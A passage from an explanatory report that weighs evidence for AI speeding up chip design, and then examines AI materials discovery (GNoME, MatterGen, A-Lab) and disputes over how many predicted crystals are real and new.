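Still, the models can hardly have halved the schedule alone. By the speed-up formula, if they helped with 60% of the work and the rest took as long as usual, that 60% would have had to go six times faster. GPT-4o's unreliable testbenches in the ChipOmni tests show that it was not good enough for this. The models more likely saved a few months at most, though this is a guess.

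Later models have probably done more. OpenAI also worked with AMD, using its models to rewrite code for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor that AMD's engineers had already optimized heavily. Power, performance and area improved by up to 14%, and AMD has included some of the changes in recently taped-out chips. OpenAI describes this as about a year's progress in under five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace. But OpenAI estimated the usual pace itself, and the estimate covers improving an existing block, not finishing a processor.

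### Other reasons for Jalapeño's speed

Broadcom's contribution was large. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom brought specific knowledge. Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and supplied the networking technology. Futurum points out that Broadcom had spent a decade developing ways to package processor dies and memory together, much of it for Google's TPUs. OpenAI's team had only about 40 people in 2025, according to TechSpot, compared with the hundreds of engineers on a typical leading-edge chip. This comparison overstates the gain in productivity because it leaves out the people at Broadcom.

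Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the design, but they also credit money, an excellent team and pragmatic design decisions. OpenAI had no older software to support, so it could choose a simple memory system and leave the awkward work of using it well to programmers and their AI tools. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a chip divided into 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory. A repeated slice is easier to design and check than 64 different units. The team also used XLS, a language for describing circuits at a higher level than Verilog. Conventional software then generates much of the detail, which saves time whether a person or a model writes the code.

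Small teams built AI chips quickly before language models could help. Google has said that it designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months, ending in 2015. The TPU was far simpler than Jalapeño and used older manufacturing technology, so the two projects are not equivalent. But Google's 15 months included manufacture and installation, while Jalapeño's 16 months ended at tape-out. Ho, who came to OpenAI from Google, would not have found a fast schedule strange.

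Money and a willing partner do not guarantee success, however. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer and achieved less. OpenAI did something unusually well, but with only one chip and no comparison project, nobody can tell how much its models, its engineers and Broadcom each contributed.

### What the industry surveys show

If AI tools were already making ordinary chip projects much faster, some sign of it might appear in the surveys that Wilson Research Group conducts for Siemens every two years. They ask whether a project met its schedule and how many versions of the chip the team had to make before production. Siemens' *Part 12* (2020) and Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) give the results from the first years of learned design tools, and Semiconductor Engineering and Siemens EDA the later ones:

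| Survey | First silicon went into production | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | Most |

A change in how the survey recruited participants makes the middle of this series unreliable. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, from Siemens' training site Verification Academy, says the survey drew participants from industry lists up to 2022, and that a sample provider found and screened them from 2024. But Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample came from purchased industry lists. If the 2024 report is correct, the method changed between 2024 and 2026, and some of the fall to 5% could come from asking different people. The change does not affect the earlier fall from 32% to 24%, which happened before language models were useful in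 chip design. Language models therefore cannot have started the decline, though they may have affected it since.

AI is now common in verification. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond evaluations and pilot projects, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. Only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine learning and optimization methods, so the 82.8% may include many participants who don't use agents. The benefits teams reported most often were better productivity and faster debugging. These reports may well be accurate even though so many projects are late, because engineers can find each bug faster and still finish late if there are more bugs to find.

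Rising complexity is the most obvious reason for that. Siemens' Harry Foster says chips now contain more processors, depend more on software and have to meet more safety and security requirements. The tools that spread first tuned digital layouts, so they could do nothing about flaws in analog circuits, which 41% of projects with a respin reported as a contributing cause in 2020. Incomplete or changing specifications are another persistent cause, and a model that writes code faster does not fix them.

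Companies may also be using the extra productivity to make more chips. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without increasing their staff nearly as much. If many companies are doing this, the industry could be far more productive than in 2020 and still deliver each chip late.

Many of the new chips come from companies that used to buy their chips, such as carmakers and cloud providers. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* argues that these newcomers underestimate verification and bring habits from software, where a company can fix a mistake after release. The explanation is sensible, though Siemens has a commercial interest in it. If the share of beginners rises, the average result can get worse even if every company improves.

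Both measures in the table have weaknesses. "Behind schedule" means behind the team's plan, and plans change. A team might plan for 24 months and take 26, then expect AI to help with its next chip, plan for 18 months and take 20. The second chip would arrive six months sooner, but the survey would record no improvement because both projects were two months late.

Some companies plan for more than one version of a chip, so a second version doesn't always mean the first one failed. An executive at Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, and that companies designing chips for their own use often budget for one. By August 2026, a second version of OpenAI's Jalapeño was in the factory, and it should deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the first. If OpenAI mass-produces the second version instead of the first, the survey's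 method would not count Jalapeño as a first-silicon success, even though the first chip ran language models well.

For these reasons the surveys cannot show that AI has failed to save time. Nobody knows how late the projects of 2026 would have been without it. But the surveys are hard to reconcile with the claim that the typical chip project is already several times faster. A gain that large should have made projects at least somewhat more punctual, unless managers had cut their schedules just as drastically.

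### Claims of tenfold gains

Sellers of design software promise far larger time savings than OpenAI reports for Jalapeño. In August 2026 Siemens EDA said that AI could cut chip design time by up to tenfold, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*. A tenfold cut would reduce a 24-month design to about ten weeks. Verification takes about half of project time, so it would have to become five times faster even if all the other work took no time.

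The customer would still have to wait for the chip to be manufactured. If manufacturing takes four months, a chip that takes 24 months to design is ready after 28 months. Designing it ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 months, making the whole project about 4.4 times faster. "Up to" also means that the figure describes the best case, which may be a small block or a single task.

The evidence behind such figures can be weak. In a Siemens announcement (2026), a manager at STMicroelectronics says that a new layout analysis tool will help to cut debugging of complex blocks by weeks, then adds that the company is "planning to test and validate the advantages". The manager is therefore predicting a saving that the company has not yet measured.

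Larger speedups can only apply to individual steps of a project. If a task takes 5% of a project's time, doing it 50 times faster makes the whole project only 1.05 times faster. Cognichip, a startup that builds AI models for chip design, talks of turning months into days. That could be true today for writing a block's RTL or exploring possible architectures, since Verkor's agent produced a simple processor in 12 hours. It is impossible for a whole chip, because manufacturing alone takes months.

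The choice of baseline can also inflate the speed-up claimed for a single step. If a task takes an engineer two eight-hour days but then waits three weeks for review, an agent that does it in an hour is 16 times faster than the engineer's working time and about 500 times faster than the calendar time. Neither figure measures how much sooner the reviewer will approve the result. A claim is useful only if the seller states the task, the baseline and who did the measuring, and most of the figures in this industry were measured by the sellers themselves.

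### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would follow similar projects, with and without the AI tools, from the same starting event to the same endpoint. The best endpoint is the first chip good enough for production, because a team can reach tape-out sooner by skipping checks and then need a respin. Both groups should have the same older automation, equally experienced engineers and similar outside help. The researchers would also have to include cancelled projects and report engineers' hours and computing costs alongside calendar time.

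Whole chips are too few and too varied for this. Suppose that projects average 24 months with a standard deviation of six, and that AI saves four. A common rule of thumb gives the number of projects needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

$$n \approx 16 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 16 \times \left(\frac{6}{4}\right)^2 = 36$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the saving. No company designs 72 comparable leading-edge chips in a few years, but a large chip has dozens of blocks, so a company could choose at random which blocks its engineers design with agents. It could count how many weeks each block takes to pass its final checks and how many bugs turn up afterwards. This would measure only part of a project, but it would be much better evidence than a customer quotation.

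Futurum suggests watching whether OpenAI's second-generation chip reaches tape-out faster than the first, Jalapeño. A shorter schedule would be only weak evidence that AI speeds up chip design, since the team will start with a working design, mature software and a partner it has worked with before. If the second chip takes longer despite these advantages and much stronger AI models, the most likely explanation is that Jalapeño was quick mainly because OpenAI kept it simple.

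## What carried over from chip design to materials and drugs

Chip design, materials research and drug discovery took up similar AI techniques at about the same time, and later exchanges between chip design and the other two fields went both ways. Chip design did not come first, as the first drug candidate credited to AI entered a clinical trial weeks before Synopsys launched DSO.ai and Google researchers described AlphaChip. AI has not mastered chip design either, and agents still fail most tests that cover a whole design.

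### Which field came first

| Date | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Drugs | Researchers use reinforcement learning to propose molecules |
| June 2018 | Materials | A graph network predicts the energies of crystals |
| December 2018 | Proteins | DeepMind's AlphaFold wins a contest for predicting protein structures |
| January 2020 | Drugs | DSP-1181, credited to AI, enters a trial in people |
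| March 2020 | Chips | Synopsys launches DSO.ai |
| April 2020 | Chips | Google researchers describe AlphaChip |
| July 2020 | Materials | A robot at the University of Liverpool chooses and runs its own chemistry experiments |
| November 2020 | Proteins | A new AlphaFold predicts many structures about as accurately as laboratory methods |
| 2021 | Chips | Samsung announces the first commercial tape-out with DSO.ai |
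| November 2023 | Materials | Google DeepMind's GNoME predicts hundreds of thousands of stable crystals |
| May 2025 | Materials | Microsoft announces a coolant found with its research platform |
| December 2025 | Chips | An agent takes a small processor from specification to layout |

The British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner used AI to develop DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said the work took less than 12 months, according to the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020). Burki's *A new paradigm for drug development* (2020) describes DSP-1181 as reportedly the first AI-developed drug in trials, but it also says the AI searched chemical libraries for relevant compounds, which sounds more like selection than invention. Entering a trial is not a success, and the developers later dropped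 the drug. Still, DSP-1181 reached trials six weeks before Synopsys (2020) announced DSO.ai. Google's preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), followed in April.

Commercial use of AI was further along in chip design than in drug design. By the end of 2022, customers had taped out 100 chips with DSO.ai, while no regulator had approved a drug designed with AI. This was probably due more to how long drugs take to test than to better methods in chip design. Biologists were already using AlphaFold's predictions routinely by then.

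### Learned scores and graph networks

Synopsys said that DeepMind's AlphaZero had inspired its chip design tool, DSO.ai. AlphaZero learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning, playing against itself with a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. Drug researchers had already adopted reinforcement learning by the time Synopsys borrowed from AlphaZero.

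Olivecrona et al. (2017), in *Molecular De Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, began with a network that writes molecules as strings of text. They first trained it on known compounds, which gave them a "prior" that writes plausible molecules. They then trained a copy, the "agent", to favor molecules with a high score. For a molecule $A$ with score $S(A)$, the agent's target probability follows

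$$\log P_{\text{target}}(A) = \log P_{\text{prior}}(A) + \sigma S(A)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how much the score matters. With $\sigma = 7$, a molecule that scores 1 should become about 1,100 times as likely as an equally plausible one that scores 0. The prior term discourages the agent from writing strings that score well but look nothing like real compounds.

In one test, a model that predicts whether a molecule acts on a dopamine receptor scored the agent's molecules and rated more than 95% of them as active. As with AlphaChip's proxy cost, a good result on the score used for training is weak evidence on its own. More encouragingly, the molecules included some known active compounds that neither the agent nor the scoring model had been trained on.

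In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for de-novo Drug Design* (2017), Popova, Isayev and Tropsha also paired a network that generates molecules with one that predicts their properties. They trained the two separately, then together, using the predictions to guide the generator. Three years later, AlphaChip still used a fixed formula as its reward, and Chen and colleagues' learned reward for macro placement came only in 2026. Drug researchers were therefore training generators on learned scores well before chip designers were.

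Graph networks also reached chemistry before AlphaChip. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, many of them at Google, showed that several existing networks for molecules were versions of one method. Information spreads along the links in rounds, as it later did between macros in AlphaChip's network. For an atom $v$ with a list of numbers $h_v$ and neighbours $N(v)$, each round adds up the neighbours' messages and updates the list:

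$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $e_{vw}$ describes the link between two atoms, and the network learns the functions $M$ and $U$. In ethanol, two carbon atoms and an oxygen form a chain, with the oxygen at one end. If the links are chemical bonds, the carbon next to the oxygen receives information about it in the first round, and the other carbon receives it in the second. After the last round, the network combines all the lists to predict a property of the whole molecule.

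A crystal is harder to turn into a graph because it has no natural boundary and often no obvious bonds, whereas a netlist's wires already define the links. In *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates for Predicting Properties of Molecules*, Jørgensen, Jacobsen and Schmidt (2018) got better predictions by linking each atom to a fixed number of nearest neighbours than by linking all atoms within a set distance. They also made each message depend on the atoms at both ends of a link, much as AlphaChip's network did two years later. The idea therefore didn't originate in chip placement, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Google's chip researchers copied it.

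### Agents on a shared research platform

Microsoft Discovery shows a transfer from materials to chips. On this platform, language-model agents search the literature, propose candidates and run simulation software. Microsoft's *Transforming R&D with agentic AI* (2025) introduced it and reported that company researchers had used it to find, in about 200 hours, a data-centre coolant free of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. At that point, Microsoft only planned to add Synopsys's chip tools.

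The agents screened 367,000 candidates, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft just launched an AI that discovered a new chemical*. That is one every two seconds, so most of the screening must have relied on fast models or many machines running in parallel. Making the coolant then took just under four months. If the two stages together took about 128 days, an instant search would have saved only eight of them. Microsoft's first measurements agreed with the predictions, but it had tested only some of the predicted properties. In a 2026 update, Microsoft repeated the 200-hour figure for the screening but reported no further tests of the coolant.

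Synopsys demonstrated its first chip-design agents on the Microsoft Discovery platform in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Synopsys Announces Expanding AI Capabilities for its Leading EDA Solutions*. Discovery became generally available in June 2026, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Discovery Hits GA as Redmond Pushes Agentic AI Into R&D* (2026). The next month, Synopsys (2026) opened two autonomous workflows on Discovery for customers to evaluate. One finds the causes of failed tests and works through the debugging. The other tunes and finishes layouts, and Synopsys says only that it improved their quality.

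In early evaluations, the debugging workflow cut cycle time by 25% to 40%. Debugging took 47% of verification engineers' time in the 2024 survey, and verification takes about half of a project. If those shares apply and the work is sequential, the whole project would be 6% to 9% shorter. A day earlier, Synopsys (2026) had claimed that another agent made verification up to 50 times faster than unspecified "traditional" workflows. The 6% to 9% estimate is a more believable guide to how much time a customer might save.

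AMD is evaluating the workflows for its next generation of products. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) treats a production commitment from AMD as something still to watch for. Synopsys did not say who measured the 25% to 40% result, so it cannot be attributed to AMD.

In *Accelerating Drug Discovery with Agentic AI and Computational Science*, Culot (2026), who runs Cadence's molecular business, wants to adapt the setup of the company's chip-design agent, ChipStack, to study proteins that a drug might target. An agent would prepare a protein's structure, simulate its motion, look for places where a drug could bind and choose the next calculation. Culot calls a fully autonomous scientist "aspirational". Cadence planned to give the first customers access in the second half of 2026, so there is no evidence yet that this shortens drug research.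 Customers can also use general coding agents such as Claude Code with Cadence's chemistry software, but that doesn't rely on anything from chip design.

### What became of the chip companies' purchases

Culot's unit began as OpenEye Scientific, a molecular-modelling company founded in 1997. Cadence agreed to buy it in July 2022 and completed the purchase that September. McLellan (2022), in *Cadence Expands into Molecular Simulation with Acquisition of OpenEye Scientific*, explains the purchase with a remark by Cadence's chief executive, Anirudh Devgan, that chip-design software is "CS + Math" (computer science and mathematics) and that the same combination suits many other fields. This explanation is partly reasonable, since both businesses need fast simulation and large-scale computing. But Cadence bought an established drug-software business, whose products 19 of the 20 largest drug companies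 already used, rather than building one from its chip tools.

OpenEye has kept its customers and continued to release products. Cadence announced that Pfizer expanded its OpenEye licence in 2023. In 2025, OpenEye released *ROCS X*, an AI search tool that compares the three-dimensional shapes of trillions of drug-like molecules. Treeline Biosciences, which helped develop the tool, has used it to find and obtain more than 150 compounds for laboratory evaluation. Chemists therefore found the results worth testing, but this does not show that any of the compounds will become a drug.

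OpenEye is a small part of Cadence's business. Cadence paid about 500 million dollars for it and expected it to bring in about 40 million in revenue in 2023, which would have been 1% of Cadence's total that year. Cadence's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists life sciences as one of three areas where the company expects AI to create demand, but its description of the company's products covers molecular modelling in two sentences.

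Synopsys's materials software mostly serves chipmaking. Its QuantumATK program simulates atoms and electrons in semiconductor materials. Synopsys (2026) reported in March that work with the equipment maker Applied Materials had made some of these simulations up to 30 times faster, and by July it was claiming up to 50 times. The speedup comes from running the calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors, so it is due more to better chips than to AI methods from chip design.

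Synopsys (2025) completed its merger with Ansys in July 2025. Ansys makes software that simulates heat, fluids, structures and electromagnetic fields, and Synopsys wanted to model whole products, such as cars, along with the chips inside them. Synopsys did not mention drug discovery or the search for new materials. A year after the merger, it demonstrated an agent that sets up and runs Ansys cooling simulations for electronics. Agents developed for chips had therefore spread to a neighbouring branch of engineering, where an existing simulator could check their work.

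### What it costs to be wrong

All three fields use the same propose-and-test loop, but their final tests are very different. The drug figures below come from two studies. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade group BIO, tracked about 9,700 drug projects. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (2018), by Moore and colleagues, covers the trials on which US regulators base their approvals.

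| | Chips | Materials | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test | Manufactured chip | Synthesized sample | Trials in patients |
| Time | 3 to 5 months | Just under 4 months for Microsoft's coolant | 10.5 years on average, for drugs that succeed |
| Cost | Tens of millions of dollars for advanced masks | No published figure for the coolant | Median of 19 million dollars for one pivotal trial |
| Outcome after earlier checks | First silicon went into production in 5% to 32% of surveyed projects | The coolant's first measured properties matched predictions | 7.9% of drugs entering trials won approval |
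| Data to learn from | Half a million training steps in five days for Nvidia's adders | About 134,000 simulated molecules in QM9, a standard data set | About 9,700 drug projects in ten years |

A failed drug is harder to recover from than a faulty first chip, even though a full set of advanced masks can cost as much as a pivotal trial and the success rates for first silicon and for drugs look similar. A respin usually delivers a corrected chip within months, but when a drug proves ineffective or harmful, its developers usually have to abandon the molecule and the years of work behind it.

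Chips are easier to predict because engineers design them to be predictable. A foundry measures how its transistors behave and supplies models of them, and its design rules keep circuits within the range that the models cover. OpenAI confirmed the improvements to Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits by testing the manufactured chip. Nobody can keep a patient's body within the range that a model covers, and Culot accepts that Cadence's approach has to adapt to "the scientific and experimental realities of biology". Even for chips, predictions become accurate only late in the design, as AlphaChip's proxy cost showed.

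Materials research has good simulations of some properties, but they are slow. According to Applied Materials, the standard quantum-mechanical calculation often takes hours or days, and sometimes weeks, and one step of a chemical process can require thousands of searches for possible reactions. At a day each, a thousand searches would occupy one machine for almost three years. A graph network trained on earlier simulations can predict the result in a fraction of a second, but it also learns the simulations' errors. Gilmer and colleagues had such good results in 2017 that they recommended moving on to larger molecules or more accurate data. A correct prediction is also of little use if nobody can make the material.

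Drug developers have many candidates but few measured outcomes. OpenEye can search trillions of molecules, almost none of which has ever been given to a patient. PrefixRL could get another score at any time by synthesizing another adder, but drug developers have to run a clinical trial to get another clinical result.

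## Finding and making new materials

AI programs have predicted far more materials than anyone has made. Google DeepMind's GNoME added 381,000 crystals to the list of those predicted to be stable, and Microsoft's MatterGen can generate crystals with requested properties. But when physicists at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted materials from public databases in 2026, only eight formed, and only three of those were clearly new compounds. Robotic laboratories typically need about a sixth as many experiments to improve a material as simple methods such as random trials. There are no reliable figures for how much sooner a useful product arrives.

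Turning a new material into a product takes five stages. Researchers propose a candidate, predict its stability and properties, make a sample, measure it, and work out how to produce it in quantity at a reasonable price. AI has sped up proposal and prediction the most.

### What makes a crystal stable

In a crystal, atoms repeat in a regular pattern, and the smallest repeating block is the unit cell. A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other solids. To check this, researchers calculate energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics, and compare the candidate with the best mixture of competing materials that contains the same atoms:

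$$E_{\text{above hull}} = E_{\text{candidate}} - E_{\text{best mixture}}$$

The "hull" comes from a graph that plots the energy of every known compound of two elements against its composition. A string stretched underneath the points from one pure element to the other traces the convex hull, and the compounds it touches are stable.

Suppose that elements A and B each have an energy of zero, and that their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A program proposes A₃B, with an energy of −0.15. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, so the average energy would be 0.5 × (−0.40) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.20. A₃B is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. It is more stable than the pure elements, but it could still release energy by splitting into A and AB.

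A crystal on the hull can end up above it when a different crystal is discovered. If A₃B had an energy of −0.23, it would be 0.03 below the old hull and would become part of a new one. But if researchers then found a form of AB with an energy of −0.50, the energy of the mixture would drop to −0.25, and A₃B would be 0.02 above the hull.

Energy above the hull is a useful but inconclusive guide to whether a material can exist. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite, yet it lasts indefinitely. A form of hafnium oxide that interests chipmakers is typically about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form, according to *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026). DFT calculations are also sometimes wrong. They place one well-known oxide of lanthanum and manganese 0.12 eV above the hull, although chemists have made it many times.

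### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

GNoME mostly starts from known crystals and replaces some of their elements, sometimes at only some of the positions an element occupies. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that this produced more than a billion candidates. That is far too many for DFT, so a graph network first predicts each candidate's energy and filters out the unpromising ones. DFT then calculates the energies of the rest, and the results become training data for the next round.

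At the start, DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the crystals that the network predicted to be stable. After six rounds it confirmed over 80%, and the network's average error had fallen to 0.011 eV per atom. A variant of the method starts with only a chemical formula and tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms. Its success rate rose from under 3% to 33%.

GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Most were unstable when compared with one another, as A₃B was when compared with the better form of AB, so 381,000 remained on the updated hull. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

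The 80% measures agreement between the network and DFT, so it is weak evidence of how many of the crystals a chemist could make. Merchant and colleagues also searched a database of experimental structures and found 736 matches with GNoME's crystals. GNoME had used databases as they stood in March 2021, and other researchers had made these crystals independently. The matches show that some of the predictions are right, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the other crystals.

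### Are the crystals new, and are they useful?

Materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through part of GNoME's output and reported "scant evidence" of compounds that are at once novel, credible and useful in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024).

Usefulness is the easiest of the three to check. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up about 11% of the database. Some other entries look chemically impossible. One has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms. Many of those fluorine atoms are paired as molecules inside the crystal, which does not happen in any known fluoride.

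Their most serious objection concerns order. GNoME's crystals give every element its own positions, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. Such a crystal is called disordered. Heat favors disorder, and most inorganic materials are made at high temperatures. If two elements in equal numbers share a fraction $f$ of a crystal's positions, mixing them completely lowers its free energy per atom by

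$$\Delta G = f\,k\,T \ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 eV per kelvin. One of GNoME's entries, TbSmSeO₂, keeps terbium and samarium apart. These metals fill two of every five positions, so at 1,000 °C (1,273 kelvin) mixing them is worth 0.4 × 0.0000862 × 1,273 × 0.693, or about 0.03 eV per atom. Terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and almost the same size, so keeping them apart probably saves much less energy than that. GNoME's calculations miss the effect because they assume a temperature of absolute zero, where the term vanishes.

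If the two metals mix, the "new" crystal is a minor variation on a known structure. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten of the database's 384,870 entries at random and found that each corresponded to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of all entries corresponded to known structures, the chance that all ten would do so is below 5%.

Merchant and colleagues, by contrast, count 45,500 new structure types among GNoME's crystals. Some of these are probably products of the artificial ordering, because separating two similar elements makes a crystal less symmetrical, so it looks like a new type. The distribution of symmetries supports this, since the two most common symmetry types among experimentally known crystals account for about 16% of those crystals but only 2.3% of GNoME's.

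GNoME's list is still useful as a set of leads that chemists have to filter. A known structure with a new combination of elements can have valuable properties, and Cheetham and Seshadri say that most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds already on record. Merchant and colleagues used GNoME to pick out 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might be useful in batteries.

### MatterGen and crystals made to order

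GNoME proposes crystals, which researchers then search for useful properties. MatterGen instead generates crystals to fit a desired property. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, software gradually scrambles known crystals by hiding the identities of their atoms, moving the atoms and distorting the unit cell, and the network learns to reverse these changes. To generate a crystal, the network starts with a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step.

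Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained MatterGen on about 608,000 crystals with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell. They then added small adjustable parts to the network and trained it further on crystals with known properties, so that a user can request a property such as a certain stiffness. 5,000 labelled examples were enough for the further training on stiffness.

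MatterGen's stability figures depend heavily on the cutoff. After DFT adjustment, 75% of the generated structures were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, which Zeni and colleagues count as "stable", but only 3% were below the hull. The looser cutoff is defensible because it would admit the useful form of hafnium oxide, but it also admits many crystals that could lower their energy by changing into other phases.

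The best argument for MatterGen is its efficiency. Zeni and colleagues searched for extremely stiff materials, using at most 180 DFT property calculations. MatterGen found 106 candidates that met their standards for stability and novelty, while screening existing lists found 40. This is an advantage if the calculations limit the search, but the stiffness values are DFT predictions.

Zeni and colleagues also tried to make some of MatterGen's materials. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four stiffness targets, almost 33,000 in all. Filters reduced these to 75, experts chose four, and the team succeeded in making one. It was TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals. The team's best estimate of the sample's stiffness was 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the target as they reported, but the average of their four measurements was 158, or 21%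 below the target.

The sample was also disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions that were separate in MatterGen's design. Chemists had already made the disordered form in 1971, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The material made in the MatterGen paper's only laboratory test came fairly close to the requested property, but it was not new.

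*Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* reports that MatterGen becomes unreliable for unit cells with more than 20 atoms, and that diffusion models do much worse on types of material rare in their training data, such as carbides.

### A-Lab's 17 days

A chemist can spend weeks of trial and error making a crystal that can be predicted in seconds. A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was built to speed up that work. Several of its developers had also worked on GNoME or on the Materials Project, the public database that supplied its targets. For *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues chose oxides, phosphates and similar compounds that DFT placed on the hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it.

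For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of ingredients, based on how chemists made similar materials. Another model suggests a heating temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, let them cool and grind the result into powder. They then fire X-rays at it. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each material gives a characteristic pattern of peaks. Machine learning models compare the pattern with those calculated for the target and for known compounds, and estimate how much of the sample is the target.

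If the target makes up less than half of the sample, A-Lab tries to find the cause. Powders usually react two at a time, so a mixture passes through intermediate compounds. If these are almost as stable as the target, little energy is left to drive the last reaction, which stalls. This happened with the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, where the intermediates left only 0.008 eV per atom. A-Lab switched to a route that left 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

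A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days. The original paper reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Most successes came from the recipes based on published work, and the learning step succeeded with only a handful of targets where those recipes had failed. Slow reactions caused most of the failures. When people reground two of the failed samples by hand and heated them to a higher temperature, the targets formed.

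### The dispute over what A-Lab made

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published X-ray patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials at all. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 samples that counted as full successes:

| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
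| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure compared with the data was not the one predicted | 8 |
| The compound was already on record | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The peak was missing. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes smoothly between the two. The repeat distance is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a random mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should have

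$$0.75 \times 4.214 + 0.25 \times 4.172 = 4.2035$$

One A-Lab sample was almost certainly a mixed oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five of the lab's other products were probably known relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

The A-Lab team later published an *Author Correction* with a new, peer-reviewed analysis of the X-ray patterns. In it, Szymanski and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four successes as inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets. The corrected paper also states that a disordered version of a target counts as a success.

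Szymanski and colleagues defend their identification of 36 compounds, and Leeman and colleagues would still reject many of those because of the quality of the fits. But the correction effectively withdraws the claim that made A-Lab famous, that it had discovered dozens of new materials. The original number still circulates. For example, the overview *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* credits A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

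A-Lab did show that robots can plan and run solid-state chemistry around the clock. Its weak point, like that of agents that design chips, was checking the results. An X-ray pattern often cannot show whether two elements with similar numbers of electrons are ordered or mixed, so a laboratory that relies on X-rays alone sometimes cannot tell a new material from a known one, however good its software is.

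### How often the predictions come true

The Florida team, led by James Hamlin, ran an independent test with a stricter standard. Di Gianluca and colleagues picked 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and compared the X-ray patterns with ordered and disordered models.

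Eight of the 34 predicted materials formed, two of them with a slightly different structure from the one predicted. Three of the eight had already been reported, and two others were close to known compounds. The remaining three, TiPt₅Si, ZrPt₅Si and GdPt₂Ge, were entirely new. All three contain platinum, and the paper does not propose a use for them. Of the failures, ten were disordered versions of the predicted material or could not be distinguished from such a version, and 11 separated into several other materials.

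Di Gianluca and colleagues compare this with earlier attempts to make lists of predicted compounds, including those by groups under Gautier, Narayan and Prein:

| Test | Targets tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
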